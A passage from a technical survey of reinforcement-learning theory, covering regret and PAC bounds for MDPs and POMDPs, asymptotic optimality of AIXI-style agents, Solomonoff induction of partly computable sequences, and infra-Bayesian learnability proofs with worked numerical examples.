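The diameter enters because switches are rare, so each step provides little evidence. If the usual switching probability is 0.01 and the better action's is 0.012, finding that action raises the average reward from 0.5 to about 0.545. Trying it once gives a KL divergence of 0.00018, while pulling an ordinary lever that pays out with probability 0.5 or 0.545 gives 0.0041, about 23 times as much.

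For S = A = 10, D = 20 and 100 billion steps, the lower bound is about 212,000 and the upper bound about 36 billion. Their rates differ by a factor of √(DS), which is only about 14 here. The constants and the logarithm account for the remaining factor of about 12,000.

### Better rates since UCRL2

Later work has closed the gap in the rates, mostly by using the variance of the transitions and replacing the diameter with the span. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) uses variance-based confidence sets to prove a regret bound of √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of possible next states for any action. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) introduced the span into regret bounds and extended those bounds to weakly communicating MDPs. The table omits logarithms.

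| Algorithm | Leading term of regret | Must know a bound on H | Tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | no | yes |
| REGAL | HS√(AT) | yes | no |
| SCAL | HS√(AT) | yes | yes |
| EBF | √(HSAT) | yes | no |
| PMEVI-DT | √(HSAT) | no | yes |
| FOCUS | √(HSAT) | no | yes |

The rate √(HSAT) matches the lower bound up to logarithms. It conflicts with Bartlett and Tewari's lower bound, whose proof was questioned earlier. That bound is of order D₁√(SAT), where D₁ is at least as large as the span, so it can't hold in general when D₁ is large.

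*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) introduced PMEVI-DT, the first tractable algorithm to reach this rate without knowing the span. It does so only after a burn-in of order H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, which is about 10⁴⁴ when H = 10, S = 5 and A = 2. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) reduces the burn-in to H²S³A, or 25,000 steps in this example, and to HS³A, or 2,500, if the algorithm knows the span. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which made a large difference for UCRL2. The paper's algorithm, FOCUS, also has nearly constant regret in deterministic MDPs when it knows the span.

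Not knowing the span makes some extra regret unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm without this knowledge can reduce the lower-order part of its regret below order H²SA. Estimating the span first doesn't solve the problem. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) shows that no bounded number of samples is enough to compute a tight upper bound on the span. The proof uses two MDPs with optimal average rewards of 1/2 and 1/2 + ε. They look almost the same when ε is small, but their spans differ too much for one estimate to be tight for both.

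An infinite diameter makes the problem worse. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example in which an action reaches a better state with probability ε per try. If ε is positive, the optimal average reward is 1 and the diameter is 1/ε. If ε is zero, the optimal average reward is 1/2, the span is only 1/2, and the diameter is infinite. After repeated failures, a learner can't tell whether ε is zero or just very small. Without prior knowledge, an algorithm that is efficient across this family can't have logarithmic regret when ε is zero. UCRL2 does even worse because it keeps treating an unvisited state as highly rewarding and reachable with some small probability.

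On a fixed communicating MDP, UCRL2 achieves logarithmic regret with a leading term of order D²S²A ln(T)/g, where g is the gap in average reward between the best and second-best policies. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies the best possible constant in front of the logarithm and conjectures that one factor of S in the UCRL2 bound is unnecessary.

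### PAC guarantees for agents that act

A PAC guarantee for an acting agent limits the number of steps on which its policy is more than ε worse than optimal. With probability at least 1 − δ, that number is at most some F(ε, δ), however long the agent runs, but the bad steps can come at any time. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gives upper and lower bounds on this number that match up to logarithmic factors, although the upper bound assumes each action has at most two possible next states.

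PAC bounds are easiest to compare with regret in episodic problems where each episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1. An episode's shortfall is the optimal expected reward minus the expected reward of the agent's policy. Regret is the sum of these shortfalls, and a PAC bound limits how many of them exceed ε.

Neither a PAC bound nor sublinear regret implies the other. An agent with a shortfall of 0.009 in every episode makes no mistakes at ε = 0.01, but its regret grows linearly and reaches 9,000 after a million episodes. An agent that fails completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is optimal in the rest, has regret of at most √T after T episodes but makes infinitely many mistakes.

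Uniform-PAC, introduced in *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017), closes this gap by requiring the count to be small for every ε at once, with a single failure probability δ. Suppose that at most C/ε² episodes have a shortfall above ε, for every ε. Then the k-th largest shortfall is at most √(C/k), and adding these up over T episodes gives

regret ≤ 2√(CT).

With C = 1,000 and a million episodes, the uniform bound gives regret of about 63,000. A PAC bound of the same form at a single ε gives a weaker regret bound of C/ε² + εT, which is about 189,000 even at the best choice of ε. The uniform bound also doesn't require choosing ε or knowing T. But it can fail with probability δ, so expected regret can still grow like δT.

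Achieving uniform-PAC requires exploration bonuses that don't keep growing over time. The ln t term in UCB1's bonus means the agent keeps returning to every bad arm forever. *Unifying PAC and Regret* instead uses confidence intervals related to those of lil' UCB, which hold at all times and depend on the number of visits. The uniform-PAC definition doesn't directly extend to problems without episodes. UCRL2's bound on the number of steps in bad episodes comes close to a PAC bound but isn't one, because it grows like ln T.

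An agent with a simulator that can start from any state never has to travel back from a mistake. Zurek and Chen (2026) show in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* that, for H ≥ 1, order SAH ln(SA/δ)/ε² simulated transitions are enough to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. They prove that this is optimal up to a constant factor when the number of samples per state-action pair is fixed in advance. The bound still depends on the span H because errors in the transition probabilities matter more when some states are much more valuable than others.

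Discounted PAC bounds can hold even in MDPs with traps, because they compare policies from the agent's current state. In HeavenHell, an agent that goes to hell makes only one mistake, because every later action is optimal. Zamir and colleagues also study "γ-regret", which adds up the differences between the normalised optimal value at each visited state and the reward received. For the agent in hell, γ-regret never exceeds 1, whereas the normalised discounted regret used in the definition of learnability is at its maximum. So neither a discounted PAC bound nor a bound on γ-regret shows that a class is learnable.

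### Learning without seeing the state

In a partially observable problem (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the state, so it may not know whether it has recovered. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2005) addresses this with a homing strategy, which brings the agent to roughly the same distribution over states wherever it started. The paper assumes finitely many states and a connected POMDP, meaning that for any two states, some strategy has a positive probability of reaching the second from the first.

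Their general homing strategy mixes random actions with fictitious "stay" actions, which the agent skips. Skipping is necessary in the two-state cycle because the agent's position after any fixed number of real moves still depends on where it started. If a fair coin decides whether to move or skip, a single toss leaves the agent in each state with probability 1/2. In general, if K homing actions bring any two starting distributions within 1/2 of each other, measured by the sum of absolute differences, ten such runs in a row bring them within 1/1,024.

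The simpler of their two algorithms works in phases. In phase t, it tests every policy for t steps at a time, homing between tests. It then runs the best policy for a much longer period, still homing after every t steps. Each homing takes about K log₂ t steps. With K = 20, that is about 200 steps when t = 1,000 and 330 when t = 100,000. The share of time spent homing tends to zero, so the average reward tends to the optimum with probability 1.

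The other algorithm is guaranteed to get within 2ε of the optimal average reward in a finite number of steps, which is polynomial in K and the numbers of actions and observations but exponential in the optimal policy's return-mixing time. The number of states doesn't appear explicitly in this bound, but K can be enormous. Suppose the agent can pass between two rooms only by pressing the correct one of two buttons 20 times in a row, and a wrong press resets the count. This POMDP has 40 states and a diameter of 39, but an agent pressing at random needs about 2.1 million presses on average to change rooms.

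Both algorithms take a homing strategy with a known K as input, but connectivity guarantees only that some K exists. For a finite class of POMDPs, the agent can use the largest K of any member. The earlier theorem about finite subsets then extends learnability to countable classes, which covers the countable case of the claim in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. Slowly lengthening the homing runs from phase to phase should remove the need to know K. Even-Dar and colleagues assert without proof that connectivity makes the optimal average reward the same from every initial belief about the state.

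Faster learning requires more structure, because in the worst case the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the horizon. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for POMDPs whose observations are sufficiently informative about the hidden state. For the average-reward setting, *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a regret bound of order T^(2/3)√(ln T), using estimation methods developed for hidden Markov models.

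## Asymptotic optimality of universal reinforcement-learning agents

The guarantees for MDPs and POMDPs mostly assumed finitely many states and a way back from every mistake. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, assumes only that some program could generate the environment, using random numbers if necessary. It is the best policy for the mixture

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν, summed over all such environments ν,

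where the prior weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)) and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. AIXI is therefore a Bayes-optimal policy with an unusually large hypothesis class. No program can compute it.

HeavenHell and its companion both have very short programs, so the class contains both, and no family of policies can learn it. The theorem that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable countable class therefore does not apply to AIXI here.

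Pareto optimality isn't a useful criterion here either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class of environments. For any policy and any rival that acts differently at some point, the class contains an environment that gives the policy maximum reward and the rival minimum reward forever after their actions first differ.

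### Optimality from the current position

Asymptotic optimality is a more modest goal than learnability. Let V*(h) be the best normalised expected future reward available after history h, and let V(h) be the normalised expected future reward under the agent's own policy. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap V*(h) − V(h) tends to zero over time in every environment in the class. Learnability measures regret from the first step and lets γ tend to 1, whereas asymptotic optimality keeps the discounting fixed and compares the agent's policy with the best policy from the current history at each step.

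There are three main versions:

- **Strong:** the gap tends to zero with probability 1.
- **Weak:** the average of the gap over the first t steps tends to zero with probability 1.
- **In mean:** the expected gap at step t tends to zero.

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose one lever always gives reward 1 and another always gives reward 0. An agent that pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has logarithmic regret and is weakly optimal. It is not optimal in mean, because the gap is at least 1 − γ at each of those steps. Suppose instead that for each n, independently with probability 1/n, the agent pulls the bad lever at every step from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹. The expected gap tends to zero. But with probability 1 there are infinitely many of these bad stretches, and by the end of each one the agent has pulled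 the bad lever on about half of all steps so far, so it isn't weakly optimal.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly optimal in this class of environments (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*).

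*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of an agent that chooses to explore. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0 and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each i, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent tries the risky action at the start because trying it once has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe.

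If a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the risky action never yields reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.455, so the agent takes the safe action forever. If the risky action starts yielding reward at step 1,000, the agent never finds out, and its gap is 1/2 from then on, even though its predictions about the safe action are still perfect.

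### Agents that keep exploring

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal, at least if the discount function is computable. Suppose "up" gives reward 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With γ = 0.99, an agent loses about a quarter of the available value each time it plays down 29 times in a row, so a strongly optimal agent must stop doing this after some step T. Now suppose that, after step T, down instead gives reward 1 from the 29th consecutive down onwards. The agent sees the same rewards as before, so it never discovers the change. Its value stays at 1/2 or less, although at least 3/4 is available.

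Weak asymptotic optimality is possible under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. At each step t, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/t, lasting about ln t steps. This gives only about 95 exploratory steps in the first million, but the bursts eventually outlast any fixed effective horizon. If the current model makes the agent lose a lot of reward, some burst will by chance follow the optimal policy for the true environment long enough to show that the model is wrong.

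No computable deterministic policy can be weakly optimal, because a program can compute the policy's next action and reward only the other one. Very far-sighted discounting also rules out weak optimality for deterministic policies. If the weight of step k is 1/(k(k+1)), half the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t. An environment can then give its best reward only after a plan that takes as many steps as the agent has already taken, and repeatedly testing such plans takes up too much of the agent's time.

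Randomisation makes even strong optimality possible, since an agent that explores with probability 1/t explores infinitely often while that probability tends to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this idea in an agent called Inq. At each step, Inq considers information-gathering expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow one if it expects to learn more from it. Its prior has finite entropy, so it can learn only a finite amount and its exploration probability tends to zero. The proof covers all computable environments, including stochastic ones, but requires a bounded effective horizon. Leike and Hutter's 2015 survey of optimality notions lists strong optimality as impossible, but this is now known to hold only for deterministic policies.

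### Dogmatic priors

AIXI's lack of exploration makes it very sensitive to its prior. Take any computable policy π. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows π, and sends the agent to hell as soon as it deviates. They then replace ξ with

½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so observations leave their weights at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Deviating from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π for as long as π's expected reward under ξ exceeds ε.

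With ε = 0.01, the agent sticks to π even if π is very bad. If the task is to predict bits, for example, π might get only every third bit right and earn 1/3, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. The new prior reduces the weight of each original environment by a factor of at most 200, or about 8 bits. In pure sequence prediction, a change of that size raises the bound on total error by only about 5.

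Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". It is non-dogmatic in the learnability theorem's sense, because it gives every environment positive weight, but that theorem doesn't apply here. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a framework for several learning agents, still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to converge to optimal behaviour.

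### Posterior sampling and recoverability

Posterior sampling can overcome a bad prior. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that samples an environment from its posterior, follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon, and then samples again. The paper proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment μ.

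Like any Bayesian agent with a grain of truth, this one learns to predict its own future accurately. Here that future includes, with a probability that doesn't vanish, the best policy of every environment that keeps substantial posterior weight. Those environments must therefore come to agree with μ about what each of these policies earns. If the agent samples ρ, then

value of ρ's policy in μ ≈ its value in ρ ≥ value of μ's policy in ρ ≈ its value in μ.

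So ρ's policy is nearly optimal in the true environment.

Posterior sampling isn't strongly optimal, because the agent commits to its plans. In one example, the agent believes a two-step detour might start giving reward at some unknown time, but it never does. The agent keeps checking forever, and each time it takes the second step when turning back would be better, so it loses at least 0.045 in value at γ = 0.9. Cohen and colleagues describe posterior sampling as *weakly* optimal, and in their 2019 paper they credit Leike and colleagues with the proof. But Leike and colleagues prove optimality in mean and explicitly leave the weak version open.

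Proving sublinear regret takes a further assumption, that the environment is recoverable. This means that as t grows, the best expected value available at step t becomes nearly the same whether the agent has behaved optimally or as badly as possible up to then. Leike and colleagues prove that in a recoverable environment, any policy that is optimal in mean has undiscounted regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, provided that the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The theorem gives no specific rate for the growth of regret.

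Recoverability is a strong assumption under geometric discounting. In the eleven-position corridor with γ = 0.99, an agent at the wrong end is ten steps from the reward and loses 10% of its value, no matter how much time has passed. So the corridor isn't recoverable, even though the agent can always walk back. If the weight of step t is e^(−√t)/√t instead, the horizon keeps growing, and at step one million the same ten-step delay loses the agent about 0.5% of its value. With a growing horizon, every finite-state weakly communicating POMDP is recoverable.

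### Optimal after ruin

Asymptotic optimality, like a discounted PAC bound, does not penalize an agent for already being in hell. The class consisting of HeavenHell and its companion is unlearnable, yet every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in it. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out this weakness when they defined the concept.

Besides forgiving an agent's past mistakes, asymptotic optimality can require the agent to try everything. Cohen and colleagues show this for strongly optimal agents under the No Heaven assumption, which says that the agent's value cannot approach 1 in the true environment.

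To see why, suppose the agent carries out some computable plan only five times, although it keeps getting the chance. Another computable environment behaves identically until the sixth attempt and then gives maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so in the second it never collects the reward and its gap doesn't vanish. So a strongly optimal agent must carry out every such plan infinitely often. If one of the plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives 500 attempts with probability at most 0.7%, and survives forever with probability zero.

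The theorem implies that, with probability 1, the agent's destruction either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer destroy itself, though they concede that this doesn't apply to a chess program. The theorem covers any event, good or bad, so an agent that somehow made itself permanently safe would also satisfy it. It also gives no estimate of how long the agent lasts. Still, it makes AIXI's limited exploration look fairly reasonable, and Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor.

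### Predicting a sequence that is only partly computable

These results assume that the true environment is in the class. The case where it isn't is easier to study in Solomonoff induction, the prediction-only version of AIXI's mixture. If a k-bit program generates a binary sequence, the probabilities that Solomonoff induction assigns to wrong bits add up to at most about k ln 2, or 693 for a 1,000-bit program. But if every even bit copies the bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary, perhaps uncomputable, the class may contain no hypothesis that describes the whole sequence.

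Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, show that Solomonoff induction does learn to predict the even bits, provided one rescales its probabilities for 0 and 1 to add up to 1. (Some programs stop printing, so the raw probabilities can add up to less, and the raw version can fail.)

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, noticed that this theorem relies on a privately communicated proof and could find no public version of it. They prove the theorem for patterns that a program can check, including the copied bits. They also show that learning can be slow. The sum of the errors on the even bits can be infinite, though the sum of their squares is always finite. Their upper bounds grow exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern.

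Now suppose each even bit is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of everything else. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* described it as unknown whether the predictions for the even bits converge to 0.9 whatever the odd bits are. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that they do for a related predictor, but says the question is still open for ordinary Solomonoff induction.

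When the true environment lies outside the class, acting is riskier than predicting. *Performance guarantees* describes an agent with two actions, one carrying a larger penalty than the other, and neither affecting what it observes. The observations happen to spell out a message in Morse code, which promises a long run of good observations if the agent plays the action with the larger penalty until a certain turn. The agent does so, but the good observations don't come. The observations then spell out an apology and the same promise for a later turn.

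A Bayes-optimal agent can be deceived this way repeatedly. Its prior may give substantial weight to hypotheses under which such a message is true, while all its other hypotheses make the message extremely unlikely. It gives up only when the promised reward is so distant that discounting outweighs it. By then it has wasted a fixed fraction of its effective lifetime, however close γ is to 1, so its regret doesn't tend to zero. The agent fails even though its hypothesis class is learnable and none of the hypotheses contains a trap, because the environment that keeps sending false messages isn't in the class.

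This requires a contrived prior. Under a simplicity prior, a hypothesis that rewards doing the opposite of the message should have similar weight. The post suggests that a simplicity prior would probably be harder to fool, but this is uncertain because the theorem about even bits doesn't cover agents that hope for large future rewards.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Two AIXIs that play a game run into the grain-of-truth problem, because each assumes its opponent is computable and AIXI is not. The problem recurs if the agents have an oracle that answers uncomputable questions, because the best predictor for programs that use the oracle needs a stronger oracle. Solving it requires a hypothesis class that includes the agents that use it.

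A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. It correctly answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability above p, except that it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. Reflective oracles exist, and for some of them a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though there is no way for the program to determine when they have settled.

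With such an oracle, the class of hypotheses contains an optimal predictor for the whole class. Kusum uses this to handle partly computable sequences. Construct a hypothesis that copies the predictor's own probabilities on the odd bits and says that each even bit repeats the one before. This hypothesis is in the class, so the predictor's total log loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most (K + C) ln 2, where K is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and C is a constant. The odd bits cancel, leaving

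Σ −ln(probability given to the correct bit) ≤ (K + C) ln 2, summed over even bits.

If K + C is 100, the total error on the even bits is at most 69, whereas for ordinary Solomonoff induction it can be infinite. For the noisy bits, the constructed hypothesis assigns probability 0.9 instead, and the same inequality implies that the predictions converge to 0.9 with probability 1. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary Solomonoff induction because its predictions aren't computable, so a hypothesis that copies them may not be in its hypothesis class.

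Kusum also allows a hypothesis to give only a range for the next bit's probability, which amounts to a credal set. If the true probabilities always lie within the computable ranges, the predictions approach those ranges with probability 1. A Bayesian predictor can therefore learn a law about part of its data without modelling the rest.

The grain-of-truth problem is still open, as Kosoy and Pathak note. Kusum's theorems cover only prediction, and AIXI can predict accurately yet miss better actions.

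## Infra-Bayesian regret and learnability, checked step by step

Infra-Bayesian learnability has the same form as classical learnability, with a law in place of each environment. The main difference is what the agent's loss is compared with.

Let L(π, e) be the normalised discounted expected loss of policy π in environment e at discount factor γ, with every loss between 0 and 1. A law Λ allows some set of environments. (Formally, a law assigns each policy a credal set of distributions over infinite histories. For the laws discussed here, this is the closed convex hull of the distributions that the policy can produce in the allowed environments, and taking the hull doesn't change the worst case.)

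| | Classical | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | environment e | law Λ |
| Loss of π | L(π, e) | L(π, Λ) = max of L(π, e) over the environments Λ allows |
| Benchmark | min over π′ of L(π′, e) | min over π′ of L(π′, Λ) |
| Regret | L(π, e) minus benchmark | L(π, Λ) minus benchmark |
| Bayesian regret | average over a prior on environments | average over a prior on laws |
| Learnable class | some family π_γ has regret tending to 0 in every e | some family π_γ has infra-regret tending to 0 under every Λ |

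The maximin value of a law is 1 minus its benchmark loss. If a law allows only one environment, the right column reduces to the left.

### Two arms with ranges

Suppose a law puts arm A's loss probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and arm B's between 0.4 and 0.5, and lets both vary from round to round. The worst case is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so B has the lower worst-case loss and the benchmark is 0.5 per round. Always playing B has zero infra-regret, and always playing A has an infra-regret of 0.1 per round.

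If A's actual rate is 0.3 throughout and B's is 0.5, always playing B still has zero infra-regret, but its ordinary regret stays at 0.2 per round. Kosoy describes the benchmark as a "weaker notion of regret", accepted in exchange for assuming less about the environment.

Infra-regret also differs from the worst ordinary regret under the law. For fixed rates, the worst ordinary regret is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for A and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for B. Minimising the worst regret therefore favours A, whereas minimising the worst loss favours B. The two rules give different results because infra-regret takes a separate worst case for the agent and for the benchmark.

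The guarantee gets stronger if the class contains tighter laws. Suppose it also contains a law that puts A's rate between 0.2 and 0.35. Both laws are true in this example, and an agent that learns the class must have vanishing infra-regret under each. Always playing B now fails, because its loss of 0.5 is above the new benchmark of 0.35.

### Which theorems carry over

The earlier theorems about finite subsets and Bayes-optimal policies carry over to countable classes of laws. Their proofs require only that the class is countable and that regret lies between 0 and 1. Infra-regret lies in this range because its benchmark is the smallest loss that any policy can guarantee.

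The shortfall in a particular environment can be negative. Kosoy and Pathak define regret for the strategy the adversary actually uses, so an agent that plays A at a rate of 0.3 has a regret of −0.2 per round. This doesn't affect an upper bound that holds for every adversary, but dividing an average regret by a prior weight requires the worst-case definition.

The published proof for Bayes-optimal policies under laws moves a limit inside an infinite sum, as *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* does for environments, and the same repair works.

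For an optimal policy to exist, the minimum in the benchmark has to be attained. If there are finitely many actions and observations, this follows from two facts:

- The set of deterministic policies is compact. There are finitely many ways to act on histories up to any given length, so every sequence of policies has a subsequence whose members agree on longer and longer histories.
- Guaranteed loss is continuous. If two policies agree for the first T steps, their discounted losses differ by at most γᵀ in every environment, so their worst cases do too. At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, this is about 0.00004.

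A continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum, and the same argument applies to an average over a prior on laws. For more general loss functions, the proof also requires the space of infinite histories and each credal set to be compact, so that a worst distribution exists. Learnability doesn't depend on any of this, since policies within 1 − γ of optimal would also learn the class.

Considering only deterministic policies loses nothing in the classical theory, but it can matter here because an adversary can exploit a predictable agent. In Kosoy's framework, the adversary sees the arm before choosing the outcome, so we can represent a game in which randomising helps only if we treat each probability mixture of actions as an arm.

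### Auditing the bandit theorem

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that every class of infra-bandits (robust bandits) with finitely many arms is learnable. The paper's policy pulls the arm with the lowest average loss so far and occasionally explores, less and less often but without ever stopping.

Suppose there are K arms. The agent explores on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, taking the arms in turn. It treats an untried arm as having an average loss of 0. For a given law, let u be the lowest worst-case expected loss of any arm, and call an arm that achieves it the safe arm. The adversary may react to everything that has happened so far. The proof goes as follows.

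1. The benchmark is u, by definition. Always pulling the safe arm guarantees u, and an adversary that always uses each arm's worst distribution makes every pull cost at least u on average.
2. By the one-sided Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the safe arm's average loss over its first s pulls exceeds u + ε with probability at most exp(−2ε²s).
3. By a union bound and the formula for a geometric series, the probability that this happens for any s ≥ s₀ is at most δ, if s₀ is large enough.
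4. By counting exploratory rounds, the safe arm has at least s₀ pulls by round t₀ = (Ks₀)².
5. By the selection rule, every arm pulled after t₀ in a non-exploratory round has an average loss of at most u + ε before that pull, unless the event in step 3 occurs.
6. Consider the last such pull of each arm. Earlier losses on that arm average at most u + ε, the pull itself costs at most 1, and all later pulls of the arm are exploratory. Adding over the arms, the total loss in T rounds is at most (u + ε)T + K + t₀ + √T.
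7. The event in step 3 adds at most δT in expectation. Infra-regret over T rounds is therefore at most (ε + δ)T + K + t₀ + √T.
8. Summation by parts turns this into a normalised discounted infra-regret of at most ε + δ + (1 − γ)(K + t₀) + √(1 − γ). The last two terms vanish as γ tends to 1, and ε and δ can be as small as we like.

The post's version is much shorter. For step 2, it states only that the average is below u with probability approaching 1, and it omits step 6. Both gaps can be filled, but step 2 requires some care. The ordinary law of large numbers assumes independent losses. A martingale version would give convergence against each fixed adversary, but the adversary can use a different strategy for each γ. Azuma–Hoeffding gives the same bound against all of these strategies.

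The theorem is also stronger than its published proof suggests. The post proves it for countable classes by reducing to finite ones. But the policy doesn't depend on the hypothesis class, and the bound in step 8 doesn't depend on the law, so the result also holds for uncountable classes and the convergence is uniform. The theorem does require finitely many arms. If there is an arm for every real number between 0 and 1 and only one of them ever gives a reward, no family of policies can learn which one.

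As with UCB1, the adversary can't gain by deceiving the agent. Suppose A has a loss rate of 0.2 for 1,000 rounds and 0.6 afterwards, and B's loss rate is always 0.5. Ignoring chance and exploration, the agent stays with A for another 3,000 rounds, until A's average reaches 0.5. Over those rounds it loses 300 more than it would have with B, which is the same amount it saved in the first 1,000.

The resulting rate is poor. If there are two arms, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, then s₀ is 1,982 and t₀ is about 15.7 million. After a billion rounds the bound is still 0.076 per round, whereas the earlier infra-regret bound for UCB1 gives about 0.0003.

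### The shortcut through Exp3

A bound on Exp3's regret against each fixed arm gives a shorter proof and a better rate. Before the agent draws its arm in round t, the history and the adversary's strategy determine an expected loss for every arm. Call these ℓ_t(1), …, ℓ_t(K). It doesn't matter that the adversary sees the arm first, because it can prepare a response to each arm in advance. Under the law, the safe arm's expected loss is at most u after *every* history, so

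E[agent's total loss] ≤ E[Σ ℓ_t(safe arm)] + √(2TK ln K) ≤ uT + √(2TK ln K).

Infra-regret is therefore at most √(2TK ln K), or about 527 for two arms and 100,000 rounds. An adversary that reacts to the agent can make hindsight regret meaningless as a counterfactual, but the argument still holds because the law limits the safe arm's loss along the history that actually occurs.

The same comparison appears in work on Markov games, which are MDPs where an opponent also acts. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) notes that the best policy in hindsight does at least as well as the minimax policy, which in turn gets at least the value of the game. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) also notes that hindsight regret bounds regret against that value from above.

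Kosoy uses repeated zero-sum games to show how much the reduction can help. The Game UCB algorithm observes the opponent's actions and estimates every entry of the payoff matrix. If the agent has 2 actions, the opponent has 100, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the game lasts 100,000 rounds, Game UCB's regret bound is about 96,000. Exp3's bound is about 1,050 and doesn't depend on the opponent's number of actions. Kosoy notes, however, that Game UCB often does better in experiments.

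Exp3 needs random draws that the adversary can't predict. The lowest-average-loss policy is deterministic, so its proof also covers an adversary that knows every future choice the agent would make.

### Communicating infra-POMDPs

In an infra-POMDP, each hidden state and action determines a credal set for the next state, and the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state. An infra-POMDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from one to the other with probability 1 whatever the adversary does. *Performance guarantees* states that every class of finite-state communicating infra-POMDPs is learnable. The post credits the theorem to Kosoy but doesn't prove it, and no full proof seems to be public.

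The classical proof for POMDPs doesn't carry over directly. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour's homing strategy makes the agent's starting state nearly irrelevant, because fixed transition probabilities gradually mix different starting states. An adversary that chooses the transitions could prevent this mixing.

The nearest public results concern episodic Markov games in which the learner can't see the opponent's actions. In the post *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy describes one of these results as essentially a treatment of episodic infra-MDPs, where the agent sees the state. An infra-MDP can be translated into a game by having each of the opponent's actions specify a response to every action the agent might take. If the credal sets have finitely many corners, the opponent needs only finitely many actions.

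The Exp3 shortcut does not give a useful bound in these games. Hindsight regret is still an upper bound on regret against the game's value, but *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* shows that achieving sublinear hindsight regret takes a number of episodes exponential in the episode length. It also proves a bound of order K^(2/3) over K episodes for regret against the game's value.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, improve this to

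H^(3/2) S√(AK), up to logarithms,

for episodes of H steps, S states and A actions.

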